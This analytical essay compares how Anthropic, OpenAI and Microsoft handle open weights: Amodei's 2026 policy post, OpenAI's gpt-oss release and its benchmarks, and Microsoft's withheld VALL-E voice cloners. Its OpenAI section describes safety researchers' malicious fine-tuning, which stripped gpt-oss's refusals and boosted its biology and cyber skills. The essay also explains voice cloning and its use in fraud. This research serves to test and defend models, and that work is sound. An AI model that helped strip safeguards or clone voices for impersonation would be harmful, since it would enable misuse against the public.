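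By Monday 27 July Anthropic was the only one of the three that had not signed, and investors and competitors were criticising it publicly. Amodei published his post late that night, Fortune (2026) reported. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A ban on Chinese models in American businesses would do little against misuse, he argued, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US companies. He proposed three other measures:

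- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US has and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether it publishes the weights makes no difference to that danger.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would normally allow.
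- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. To work, he added, the tests would have to be global and include China.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He rejected what he took to be two of their claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

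The signatories were more cautious than his summary implies. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they did not claim that it always favours defenders. A recent case supports them on cyber defence. After attackers breached Hugging Face that month, American closed models refused to analyse the attackers' code, according to The Next Web, so investigators used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions. But the case does not address Amodei's point about biology, where a defender needs factories and clinical trials as well as a good model.

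The list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

### Commercial motives

Critics saw Anthropic's position as a way to protect its business. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, had made the charge before Amodei's post. He argued on a podcast that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would damage American companies that build on them. He added that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy", according to The Next Web.

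Mike Masnick argued in the technology blog Techdirt (2026) that a safety test would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it, so acting against distillation as well would add nothing to safety and only hurt cheaper competitors. He also feared that mandatory testing could become an expensive formality that only the largest companies could afford.

Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He also gave a reason for opposing distillation that Masnick's argument does not address. A test before release might stop a company from selling a dangerous model, but it would not stop an authoritarian government from using one in secret. If distillation helps China build stronger models, restricting it could reduce that danger. It would also protect Anthropic's sales, so the proposal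 is consistent with either a safety or a commercial motive. Amodei also supported testing exemptions for less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would reduce the burden Masnick feared.

Critics can also cite Anthropic's objection in June to the government's restriction of Fable 5. The company said the capability at issue was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which resembles the futility argument for open weights. The Next Web accused Anthropic of using the argument only when it suited its business, but conceded that objecting to the restriction is compatible with keeping weights closed. Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model that it could still monitor and switch off, and GPT-5.5 was also closed and under its developer's control.

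The commercial motive is large enough to explain why Anthropic withholds its best models. Axios reported that business customers were still paying premium prices for Claude in the summer of 2026, despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, hosting companies could offer the same model without paying to train it, and competition would probably push the price down sharply. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to list its shares.

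The safety and commercial explanations therefore predict the same decision for Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's actions reveal more about its motives when safety costs it money. It initially offered Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered unusually dangerous in cybersecurity, to only a few organisations, although many others would presumably have paid for it. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks.

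A six-week delay could be expensive with K3.1 Pro about three months behind and a share listing ahead. This makes it less plausible that Anthropic uses safety only as a cover for profit. The company may still benefit from appearing cautious, and Masnick suspects that it treats warnings about its own products as marketing. The delay also doesn't show why the weights stay private, since Anthropic could take safety seriously and still withhold them mainly for the money.

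A better test would be a model that is safe to publish but still valuable to sell. Research on modular training could provide one if it succeeded and independent testers found that people could not restore the model's dangerous abilities after downloading it. If Anthropic then published the weights despite the lost sales, that would strongly support the safety explanation. If it kept them private, commercial interest would be the more likely reason.

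The reasons Amodei gave in his July post for keeping weights closed apply much less to Anthropic's retired models than to Fable 5. Anthropic no longer sells Claude 2 or Claude 3 Haiku, and when it ran them under ASL-2 it considered their capabilities well short of dangerous. Anthropic would lose few sales by publishing their weights, and doing so would help the researchers whose loss of access it regrets. The company may have other reasons that Amodei did not mention in the post. The weights might reveal training methods that competitors could use, or the company might worry that someone will later find a way to make an old model more dangerous.

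## OpenAI: open weights for smaller models, closed weights at the frontier

On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board with a plan to publish a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had published its image generator, Stable Diffusion, a few weeks earlier. Altman thought releasing OpenAI's model would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new projects to raise money (Willison, 2026). The email became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded.

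OpenAI only partly carried out its plan to release the weights of smaller models and keep its strongest models closed. It kept the strongest models closed throughout, but after GPT-2 in 2019 it published no language model weights until August 2025, when it released two small models called gpt-oss.

### The plan of 2022

Altman expected that if OpenAI gave away a good enough model, this would discourage other groups from building and publishing their own, and investors from funding that work, rather than set off a cascade of releases.

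OpenAI would have lost little of its technical lead under the plan. GPT-3 was already two years old, and OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to its board that summer. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition from the court files in which Helen Toner, then a board member, mentioned the demonstration. So in 2022 Altman was already considering publishing a weaker model while keeping a much better one private, as OpenAI did three years later.

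Heath also published text messages from 2022 in which OpenAI's leaders discussed Stability. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, worried that the company was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wanted to reach the growing number of developers eager to build things, partly to protect OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing something out within weeks just because Stability was about to publish a similar model. Neither mentioned misuse in these messages, though they are short extracts from thousands of pages of evidence and the subject may well have come up elsewhere. The messages do show that competition was a large part of how OpenAI's leaders thought about open weights.

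OpenAI published weights for other kinds of model, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text. Its next major language product was ChatGPT, which it launched as a hosted service on 30 November 2022, two months after Altman's email. Forbes, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn but changed its mind in November, after its alternatives had failed to catch on internally and while tools such as Stable Diffusion were drawing huge interest. Stability's open release seems to have helped push OpenAI to widen hosted access instead of publishing weights. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, which gave the company a much larger hosted business to protect.

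### From Llama 3.1 405B to gpt-oss

OpenAI published no language model weights for just over a year after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. About halfway through that period, after DeepSeek had published R1, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He was answering a question about model weights in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit. In the full answer, which Willison reproduced, he said that this was his personal view, that not everyone at OpenAI shared it, and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority". Altman did not commit the company to anything, so his remark was weaker than the short quotation suggests.

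About two months later, on 1 April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as saying the company planned to release "a very capable open language model in the coming months". Lightcap attributed the decision to conversations with start-ups and developers. Some wanted to train a model further for specialised tasks or adjust how quickly it responded, while others wanted to run it on their own premises and keep full control of their data. OpenAI's API served these customers poorly, so an open model could win their business without drawing many paying users away from the API.

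Altman then postponed the release twice. In June he moved it to later in the summer. In July he called off a launch planned for the following week, saying OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The details below come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025):

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
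|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 21 billion | 117 billion |
| Weights active for each token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Memory needed | 16 GB | 80 GB, on a single graphics processor |
| Closed OpenAI model with similar results | o3-mini | o4-mini |

OpenAI released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, modify and sell them with few conditions. It also published software for running them, but not the training data, which it described only as mostly English text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. The smaller model can run on a well-equipped laptop. It resembles the model Altman described to the board almost three years earlier, although it is far more capable than GPT-3.

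### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI made its political case on the same day in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and argued that the two complement each other. It said open models would help small organisations, poorer countries and governments that cannot let data leave their territory, and would encourage other countries to build on American technology. OpenAI also noted that the White House's new AI Action Plan had endorsed open weights for similar reasons.

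These reasons are plausible, but OpenAI wrote them partly for governments whose favour it wanted. Altman's 2022 email is better evidence of what he thought, because he was writing to his own board and had no reason to disguise his motive. But the email is much older, and by August 2025 several Chinese laboratories had published strong models, so OpenAI could no longer expect to discourage others by being first.

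Whether OpenAI wanted to weaken a competitor or spread American technology, it needed an open model good enough for people to choose over the alternatives, but it did not need to release the weights of its best model.

### The distance from OpenAI's closed models

OpenAI had put o4-mini on sale in April 2025. By publishing gpt-oss-120b, it therefore gave away a model nearly as good at reasoning as a product less than four months old. But two days later it launched GPT-5, which it offered only through ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's own figures for the open models and for GPT-5 at launch show how much it held back:

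| Benchmark | What it tests | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, without tools | Competition mathematics | 91.7% | 92.5% | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 60.7% | 62.4% | 74.9% |
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health conversations | 10.8% | 30.0% | 46.2% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 34.2% | 44.4% | 88.0% |

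GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same in competition mathematics, but GPT-5 scored about twice as high at editing code. Different test conditions could explain a few points of that 44-point gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Companies were also willing to pay for coding, so OpenAI kept a large advantage in a commercially important area.

The open models were also less accurate on factual questions. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 17% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA and o4-mini answered 23%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On questions about people, gpt-oss-120b gave false answers 49% of the time and o4-mini 36%. OpenAI had expected this because smaller models can store fewer facts.

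On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3% and o3, a stronger closed model, averaged 88.8%. In Yoruba the gap was almost 16 points. OpenAI hoped that open models would help emerging markets, but some people in those markets would get a noticeably worse model in their own language. Both gpt-oss models also worked only with text.

A company could do a great deal with gpt-oss while keeping its data on its own computers, but it still had to pay OpenAI or a competitor for hosted access if it wanted the best available coding assistant.

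### Making the model as harmful as possible

Developers often test an open model by sending it dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out that attackers can retrain a model after downloading it, which this method doesn't account for. Before gpt-oss-120b was released, they therefore retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured what it could do. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

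OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. This assumption is sensible, since a group that could train its own would gain much less from OpenAI's model.

The team first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. OpenAI's safety training therefore offered little protection against a competent attacker. The team then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They trained the biology version with specialist material and a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

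The team judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below this level, so the team compared the altered gpt-oss with o3. If the altered model was no more capable, it was probably below the level too.

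In biology, the altered model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and below it on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, and the altered model and o3 performed about equally on average. In a broader assessment that included attempts by its staff to misuse the model, SecureBio found it less reliable than o3.

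Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The altered model scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

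Another of OpenAI's precautions seems to have achieved little. The company roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, hoping to limit the model's dangerous knowledge. Yet gpt-oss performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. The team thought this might at least mean that attackers would gain little by training the model on the missing material.

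### What the reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created a new test from procedures that experts had used themselves but never put online.

METR (2025) reported that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft but kept its conclusions. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

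METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations. OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High level. The company said it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, even to METR.

This gap matters because o3 was close to the threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss therefore depended heavily on one kind of task. One reviewer had suggested removing ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test measured the same ability. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether keeping it was the more cautious choice, because a high score could push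 a model over the threshold, or the less cautious one, because a low score could keep a model below it.

METR also noted that OpenAI had left out a scenario in which a biology company with far more money than the imagined attacker retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the improved weights. Anyone could then misuse them without the company's budget or expertise.

### Marginal and absolute risk

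Marginal harm mattered more in OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss than in its earlier releases, because OpenAI could do little to limit harm once the weights were public. Wallace and colleagues could not measure how many attacks gpt-oss would add, so they compared its test scores with those of existing open models. They assumed that a model adds little harm if attackers can already download one that is about as capable.

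OpenAI initially compared the altered gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, an updated version of R1. On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model did with a web browser. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, appeared during testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss on biology. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

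While OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, the model's estimated marginal harm fell because competitors had published better models. A release cascade can happen this way even when every developer takes safety seriously.

The method could have overstated or understated the risk that gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do, which would make gpt-oss look worse than it was. But a determined attacker with better data or software than OpenAI had used might have got more out of gpt-oss. Even before retraining, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on the new test of unpublished laboratory procedures, so it probably added some capability. The team acknowledged that the model "may contribute" some new biological capability, but judged the amount small.

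That judgement seems reasonable for August 2025. A fixed threshold for absolute risk would not change when a competitor released a model, and Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute risk as well to guard against cumulative harm from a series of releases.

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system that could carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having reached the company's own High threshold in biology. It later published gpt-oss, but only after concluding that the model would stay below that threshold even in an attacker's hands.

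These tests can give different answers as open models improve. By July 2026, Kimi K3 was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on many tasks, so a purely marginal test would probably have allowed OpenAI to publish a much stronger model than gpt-oss, at least where K3 was equally capable. An absolute threshold could still have ruled out that release. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought developers would then need new ways to stop people from retraining models for harmful tasks, and better public defences against biological and cyber threats.

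### The response to Kimi K3

Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as its head of strategic futures, called Kimi K3 a very good model in a post on X the day after Moonshot announced it. He doubted that distillation could explain its performance and thought it roughly matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026 at agentic coding. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Ball also said he "might be fine" with open weights at this level of marginal risk, but was surprised that the Chinese government was fine with them.

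Ball called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and suggested that Chinese laboratories liked the cover this gave to AI as a whole. He also argued that open models would slow AI development by discouraging investment, because companies have less hope of earning back what they spend on training and data centres if customers can get a good model for free. He feared that governments would eventually have to provide AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism".

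The investment argument is coherent, but it depends on how close free models are to closed ones. By Ball's own estimate, K3 matched models that were at least three and a half months old. Closed developers could still charge for that lead, and open models also cost money to run. The argument would be stronger if open models caught up completely and stayed level.

Ball had a simpler explanation for why Chinese companies published their weights. They were behind, he wrote, and few people would pay for Chinese models that were not among the best. OpenAI's position in 2025 was arguably similar. It gave up relatively little revenue by publishing gpt-oss because it had a better model ready to sell.

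Dellinger thought that Ball was mainly worried about OpenAI's profits. David Sacks made a similar accusation on X, writing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Ball had predicted that the Trump administration would see Chinese models as a threat. He wrote that it would not need to ban them, because a warning about possible backdoors, whether or not they existed, would create enough regulatory risk to put off businesses in regulated industries.

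Ball was expressing his own views. About a week later, OpenAI signed the open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, so his post is a poor guide to company policy.

Closed developers were also competing on price, and by the end of October their models were the best choice at nearly every budget in Village's comparison. The comparison covers closed developers as a group and does not show how much OpenAI contributed. It does suggest that a company losing customers to a free model can offer a cheaper hosted model, and keep control of it, instead of publishing weights.

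### What stayed closed

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had not released the weights of any of its main language models since GPT-2. GPT-3, GPT-4, o3 and o4-mini remained closed, as did GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss. OpenAI also withheld the versions of gpt-oss it had deliberately made harmful, and only outlined its method for producing them.

In October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models based on gpt-oss that check whether text breaks rules written by the user. These let developers build some of the protections that OpenAI applies on its own servers, but did not bring its open models much closer to its best closed ones.

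In early December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was still the strongest American open-weight model on Raschka's chart, about six months behind the closed models. Any open model from OpenAI was therefore further behind.

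## Microsoft's VALL-E and VALL-E 2

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model that could read any text aloud in the voice of a speaker it wasn't trained on, using a three-second sample of that person's speech. Microsoft gave the public no access to VALL-E or to VALL-E 2, an improved version from June 2024, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their closed models.

Although Microsoft withheld the VALL-E models, its researchers published the method in detail. The company also sold voice cloning to approved customers through Azure, its cloud business, so it remained in the market for cloned voices.

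### How VALL-E clones a voice

VALL-E can imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio without being retrained on that speaker, which is called zero-shot voice cloning. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) treats this as a language problem. VALL-E continues a recording token by token, much as a language model continues a text.

To do this, VALL-E needs sound in the form of tokens. Audio at the quality it uses contains 24,000 numbers per second, far too many to predict one by one. The team used EnCodec, an existing open-source codec (a program that compresses and restores audio). EnCodec divides each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight tokens. The first token gives a rough version of the sound, and each later token corrects some of the remaining error. The tokens therefore form eight layers, with the early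 ones carrying basic properties such as the speaker's identity and the later ones adding fine detail.

For a three-second recording, the count is:

3 seconds × 75 frames per second × 8 tokens per frame = 1,800 tokens

The uncompressed recording would contain 72,000 numbers.

To clone a voice, the user supplies a recording of the speaker, a transcript of it and the new text. VALL-E then works in four steps:

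1. It converts the transcript and the new text into phonemes, the units of sound that make up words. EnCodec converts the recording into tokens.
2. One model takes the phonemes and the 225 first-layer tokens of the recording. It continues the sequence one token at a time until it has covered the new text.
3. Another model fills in layers two to eight. It handles one layer at a time but predicts all the tokens in that layer at once.
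4. EnCodec turns the finished tokens back into sound.

Wang and colleagues expressed the two models' work as a single probability. In slightly simplified notation:

p(C | x, R) = p(c₁ | x, r₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, R) × … × p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, R)

Here C is all the tokens of the new speech, and c₁ to c₈ are its eight layers. The phonemes are x, the recording's tokens are R, and r₁ is the recording's first layer. The sequential model computes the first factor, using only r₁ from the recording. The model that fills in the detail computes the other seven, using all of R and every layer completed so far.

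Predicting only the first layer of tokens in sequence saves a lot of time. Ten seconds of speech requires 750 sequential predictions for that layer, but only seven further passes for the remaining 5,250 tokens. The first layer has to be sequential because people speak at different speeds, so the model must determine the length of the new speech as it generates it.

The researchers trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks with about 7,000 speakers. Earlier systems had used 600 hours at most, usually of clean studio recordings. With so much varied audio, VALL-E also learned to copy the speaker's emotion, such as anger, and the sample's acoustics, such as an echo. This would be useful for dubbing films, but it would also make faked phone messages more convincing.

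### How researchers measure a cloned voice

A good clone has to say the right words, sound like the right person and sound natural. Voice papers typically use separate measures for each:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and researchers compare the result with the intended text | 0% is perfect |
| Speaker similarity | Software for verifying speakers compares the cloned speech with the sample | −1 to 1, higher is more similar |
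| Similarity opinion score (SMOS) | Listeners rate how much the voice resembles the speaker's | 1 to 5 |
| Comparative opinion score (CMOS) | Listeners compare the naturalness of two recordings | −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better) |

The word error rate counts three kinds of mistake:

word error rate = (words replaced + words missed + words added) / words in the intended text

Suppose a voice model reads a 100-word text, and the speech recognition software's transcript has three wrong words, two missing words and one repeated word. The word error rate is 6%. Some of those errors may come from the recognition software, so researchers also run recordings of human speech through it for comparison.

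The speaker-similarity score should also be compared with the score for two genuine recordings of the same person, which never match exactly and averaged 0.754 in Wang and colleagues' test. The score is directly relevant to the risk of someone impersonating a bank customer, because banks that identify customers by voice use similar software.

### VALL-E's results

The team compared VALL-E with YourTTS, the best earlier zero-shot system, whose weights were publicly available. They used recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and VCTK, in which people with a wide range of accents read sentences aloud. None of the test speakers appeared in VALL-E's training data.

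| Test | YourTTS | VALL-E | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech: word error rate | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| LibriSpeech: speaker similarity | 0.337 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| LibriSpeech: listeners' similarity score | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| LibriSpeech: naturalness compared with VALL-E | −0.12 | 0 | +0.17 |
| VCTK: listeners' similarity score | 3.70 | 3.81 | 4.29 |
| VCTK: naturalness compared with VALL-E | −0.23 | 0 | −0.04 |

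On LibriSpeech, listeners thought VALL-E's imitations resembled the speaker almost as closely as real recordings did, though automated measurements still showed a clear difference. VALL-E did worse with the varied accents in VCTK, probably because the audiobooks it was trained on had less variety. Its small lead over YourTTS in speaker similarity on VCTK understates the improvement, since YourTTS had been trained on 49 of the 60 test speakers.

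When the researchers removed the sample recording from the sequential model's input, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the other model could still use the recording.

VALL-E also sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. Still, it imitated unfamiliar voices much better than a model anyone could download, so in January 2023 the argument that withholding its weights was futile was weak.

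### What VALL-E 2 changed

VALL-E's mistakes came partly from the way it chose tokens. At each step, the sequential model assigned a probability to every possible token, and VALL-E picked one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A bad token was unlikely at any one step but likely to appear over many steps. If bad tokens had a combined probability of 0.5% at each step, for example, ten seconds of speech would contain about four.

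A common remedy is nucleus sampling, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Liu's *VALL-E 2*, an article for Microsoft Research Asia, explains that this reduces garbled words but can lead the model to produce silence to avoid mistakes. The model can also get stuck in an endless loop.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *VALL-E 2* and called the result repetition-aware sampling. The model first picks a token by nucleus sampling, then checks how often that token occurs in the recent sequence. In the team's tests, it checked the last ten tokens. If the chosen token made up more than a tenth of them, the model discarded it and drew again at random from all possible tokens. This lets the model escape loops while still choosing most tokens by the safer nucleus sampling, and the extra check takes almost no time.

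The other change, grouped code modelling, makes the sequential model predict several first-layer tokens per step. With groups of two, ten seconds of speech takes 375 steps instead of 750. Groups of two performed about as well as single tokens on most automatic tests, but larger groups were less accurate. With groups of eight, the word error rate on LibriSpeech was 4.2%, compared with 1.5% for single tokens.

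The team retrained the original VALL-E on the same 50,000 hours of audiobooks as VALL-E 2 to make the comparison fair. These are the LibriSpeech results for single tokens and one attempt per sentence:

| Measure | VALL-E, retrained | VALL-E 2 | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Speaker similarity | 0.633 | 0.643 | 0.779 |
| Listeners' similarity score | 4.45 | 4.61 | 4.13 |
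| Naturalness compared with real recordings | −0.268 | +0.033 | 0 |

VALL-E's scores differ from those in the 2023 paper because the researchers changed the training data, the recognition software and the listeners.

VALL-E 2 mainly improved reliability. It made half as many word errors as the original, while its automatic similarity score barely rose. But when the researchers generated each sentence five times and let software pick the best version, the original model's error rate fell to 0.8%, almost the same as VALL-E 2's 0.7%. Someone faking a voice message could do the same, or listen to several versions and keep the best. The original VALL-E would therefore have been nearly as useful as VALL-E 2 to a patient fraudster faking messages, but less useful in a live conversation, which leaves no time to choose.

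### The limits of "human parity"

Chen and colleagues announced that VALL-E 2 was the first zero-shot system to achieve human parity, meaning that its speech scored better than real recordings on word errors, naturalness and listeners' similarity ratings. They noted that this conclusion rested solely on the LibriSpeech and VCTK datasets.

Even on those datasets, the evidence is mixed. VALL-E 2's lead in naturalness on LibriSpeech was 0.033 points on a scale from −3 to 3, with only 40 test sentences, so it is best treated as a tie. Listeners also rated the imitations as closer to the sample than another real recording of the same person, probably because the model copies the tone and background of that one sample, whereas people sound a little different from one sentence to the next.

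The software gave the opposite ranking, with real recordings well ahead at 0.779. Compression explains some of the difference, because real recordings scored only 0.715 after the researchers compressed and restored them with EnCodec. VALL-E 2's imitations still scored lower than those compressed recordings.

On VCTK, VALL-E 2 matched real recordings in listeners' similarity ratings, at 4.47, when it used three-second samples and groups of two. But with ten-second samples, its best score was 4.26, against 4.74 for real speech. With three-second samples, its word error rate was higher than that of real recordings, at 0.9% against 0.3%, unless it had five attempts.

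Both datasets also consist of recordings of people reading aloud. A fraudster would more likely start with a noisy clip from social media and want to imitate ordinary conversation, which these tests do not cover. But a worried relative on a poor phone line is easier to fool than a listener comparing recordings. The results show that VALL-E 2 was a very good voice cloner, but not how many people it would have deceived.

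### What Microsoft withheld, and its reasons

Microsoft published papers and audio samples for both models but did not release the weights, the code or a hosted version. In May 2023, a customer asked on the company's support forum which subscription would give her access to VALL-E (Barton, 2023). A Microsoft moderator replied that VALL-E was a research project, was not available to the public in any form and had no waiting list, and suggested Azure's Custom Neural Voice instead.

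Microsoft treated related models the same way. About two months after VALL-E appeared, Slator's *Microsoft VALL-E X Voice Replicator* noted that Microsoft had not released the code for VALL-E X, a version that reproduces a speaker's voice in another language. On the web page for VALL-E R, a faster variant, Microsoft says it has no plans to use the model in a product or widen access.

At the end of July 2026, Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* still carried the same notice that the company had no plans to put VALL-E 2 in a product or "expand access to the public". That spring, an AI-generated news article, *Microsoft Open-Sources VALL-E 2*, reported that Microsoft had published the weights. The article is not credible because it contradicts Microsoft's notice, names the wrong training dataset, and reports test scores that do not appear in the paper.

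VALL-E therefore counts as a case where the developer kept the weights closed. Microsoft published the weights of another voice model, VibeVoice, in 2025, but that model belongs to a different family.

In its ethics statement for VALL-E 2, Microsoft warned that people might misuse the model to impersonate a specific speaker or to fool systems that identify people by voice. It said its experiments assumed that the target speaker had agreed to the imitation. For real use with speakers the model had not heard in training, it wrote that there should be two safeguards:

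- a procedure to ensure that the speaker approves the use of their voice
- a model that detects synthetic speech

Microsoft makes the same recommendations on its page for the original VALL-E. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues mentioned only that a detector could be built, so the company added the consent requirement later.

The consent procedure is a good argument for hosted access, since anyone running downloaded weights could skip it. A detector would work whether the model was hosted or its weights were released, but only if people who received a recording thought to use it.

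Microsoft described VALL-E 2 as purely a research project, said it had no plans to release it, and then listed possible misuses. It never wrote that it withheld the models because of these risks. The list suggests that they were the reason, but research groups also leave models unpublished because nobody wants to maintain them or because the company may want to sell something similar.

### Azure's restricted voice services

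Microsoft already restricted sales of synthetic voices when it announced VALL-E. Under its Limited Access policy, customers had to apply and describe how they would use Custom Neural Voice, which lets a business create a voice for its brand. The company was tightening access about half a year before the VALL-E paper appeared, requiring businesses already using the service on 21 June 2022 to register again by the end of June 2023.

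The amount of speech that Azure needed fell quickly in the following years:

| Azure service or model | Speech needed from the person |
|---|---|
| Professional voice | About 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| Personal voice, preview in November 2023 | 1 minute |
| DragonV2.1 for personal voice, announced in July 2025 | 5 to 90 seconds |
| MAI-Voice-2, June 2026 | 5 to 60 seconds |

Microsoft began offering rapid voice cloning through its personal voice feature ten months after the VALL-E paper. According to *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (QinyingLiao, 2023), customers could use it only for approved purposes. They could dub films and other entertainment, or build the feature into an app such as a voice assistant. In an app, the voice could not read out text written by users, and users could not publish or share the results. Microsoft also added watermarks, hidden signals that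 identify the audio as synthetic and show which voice the customer used.

Every speaker has to record a consent statement that gives their own name and the company's, and acknowledges that the company will use recordings to create a synthetic version of their voice. Microsoft also uses the statement to check that the person giving consent is the person in the voice sample. Someone could try to fake the statement with an open voice-cloning model, so the review of each customer is an important second safeguard.

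Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* also requires business customers that offer personal voice to outside users to take technical measures against unapproved uses and to let people withdraw their voice at any time. By July 2025, Microsoft could detect its watermarks with more than 99.7% accuracy on average, even after various kinds of editing, according to *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* (Bohan_Li1, 2025).

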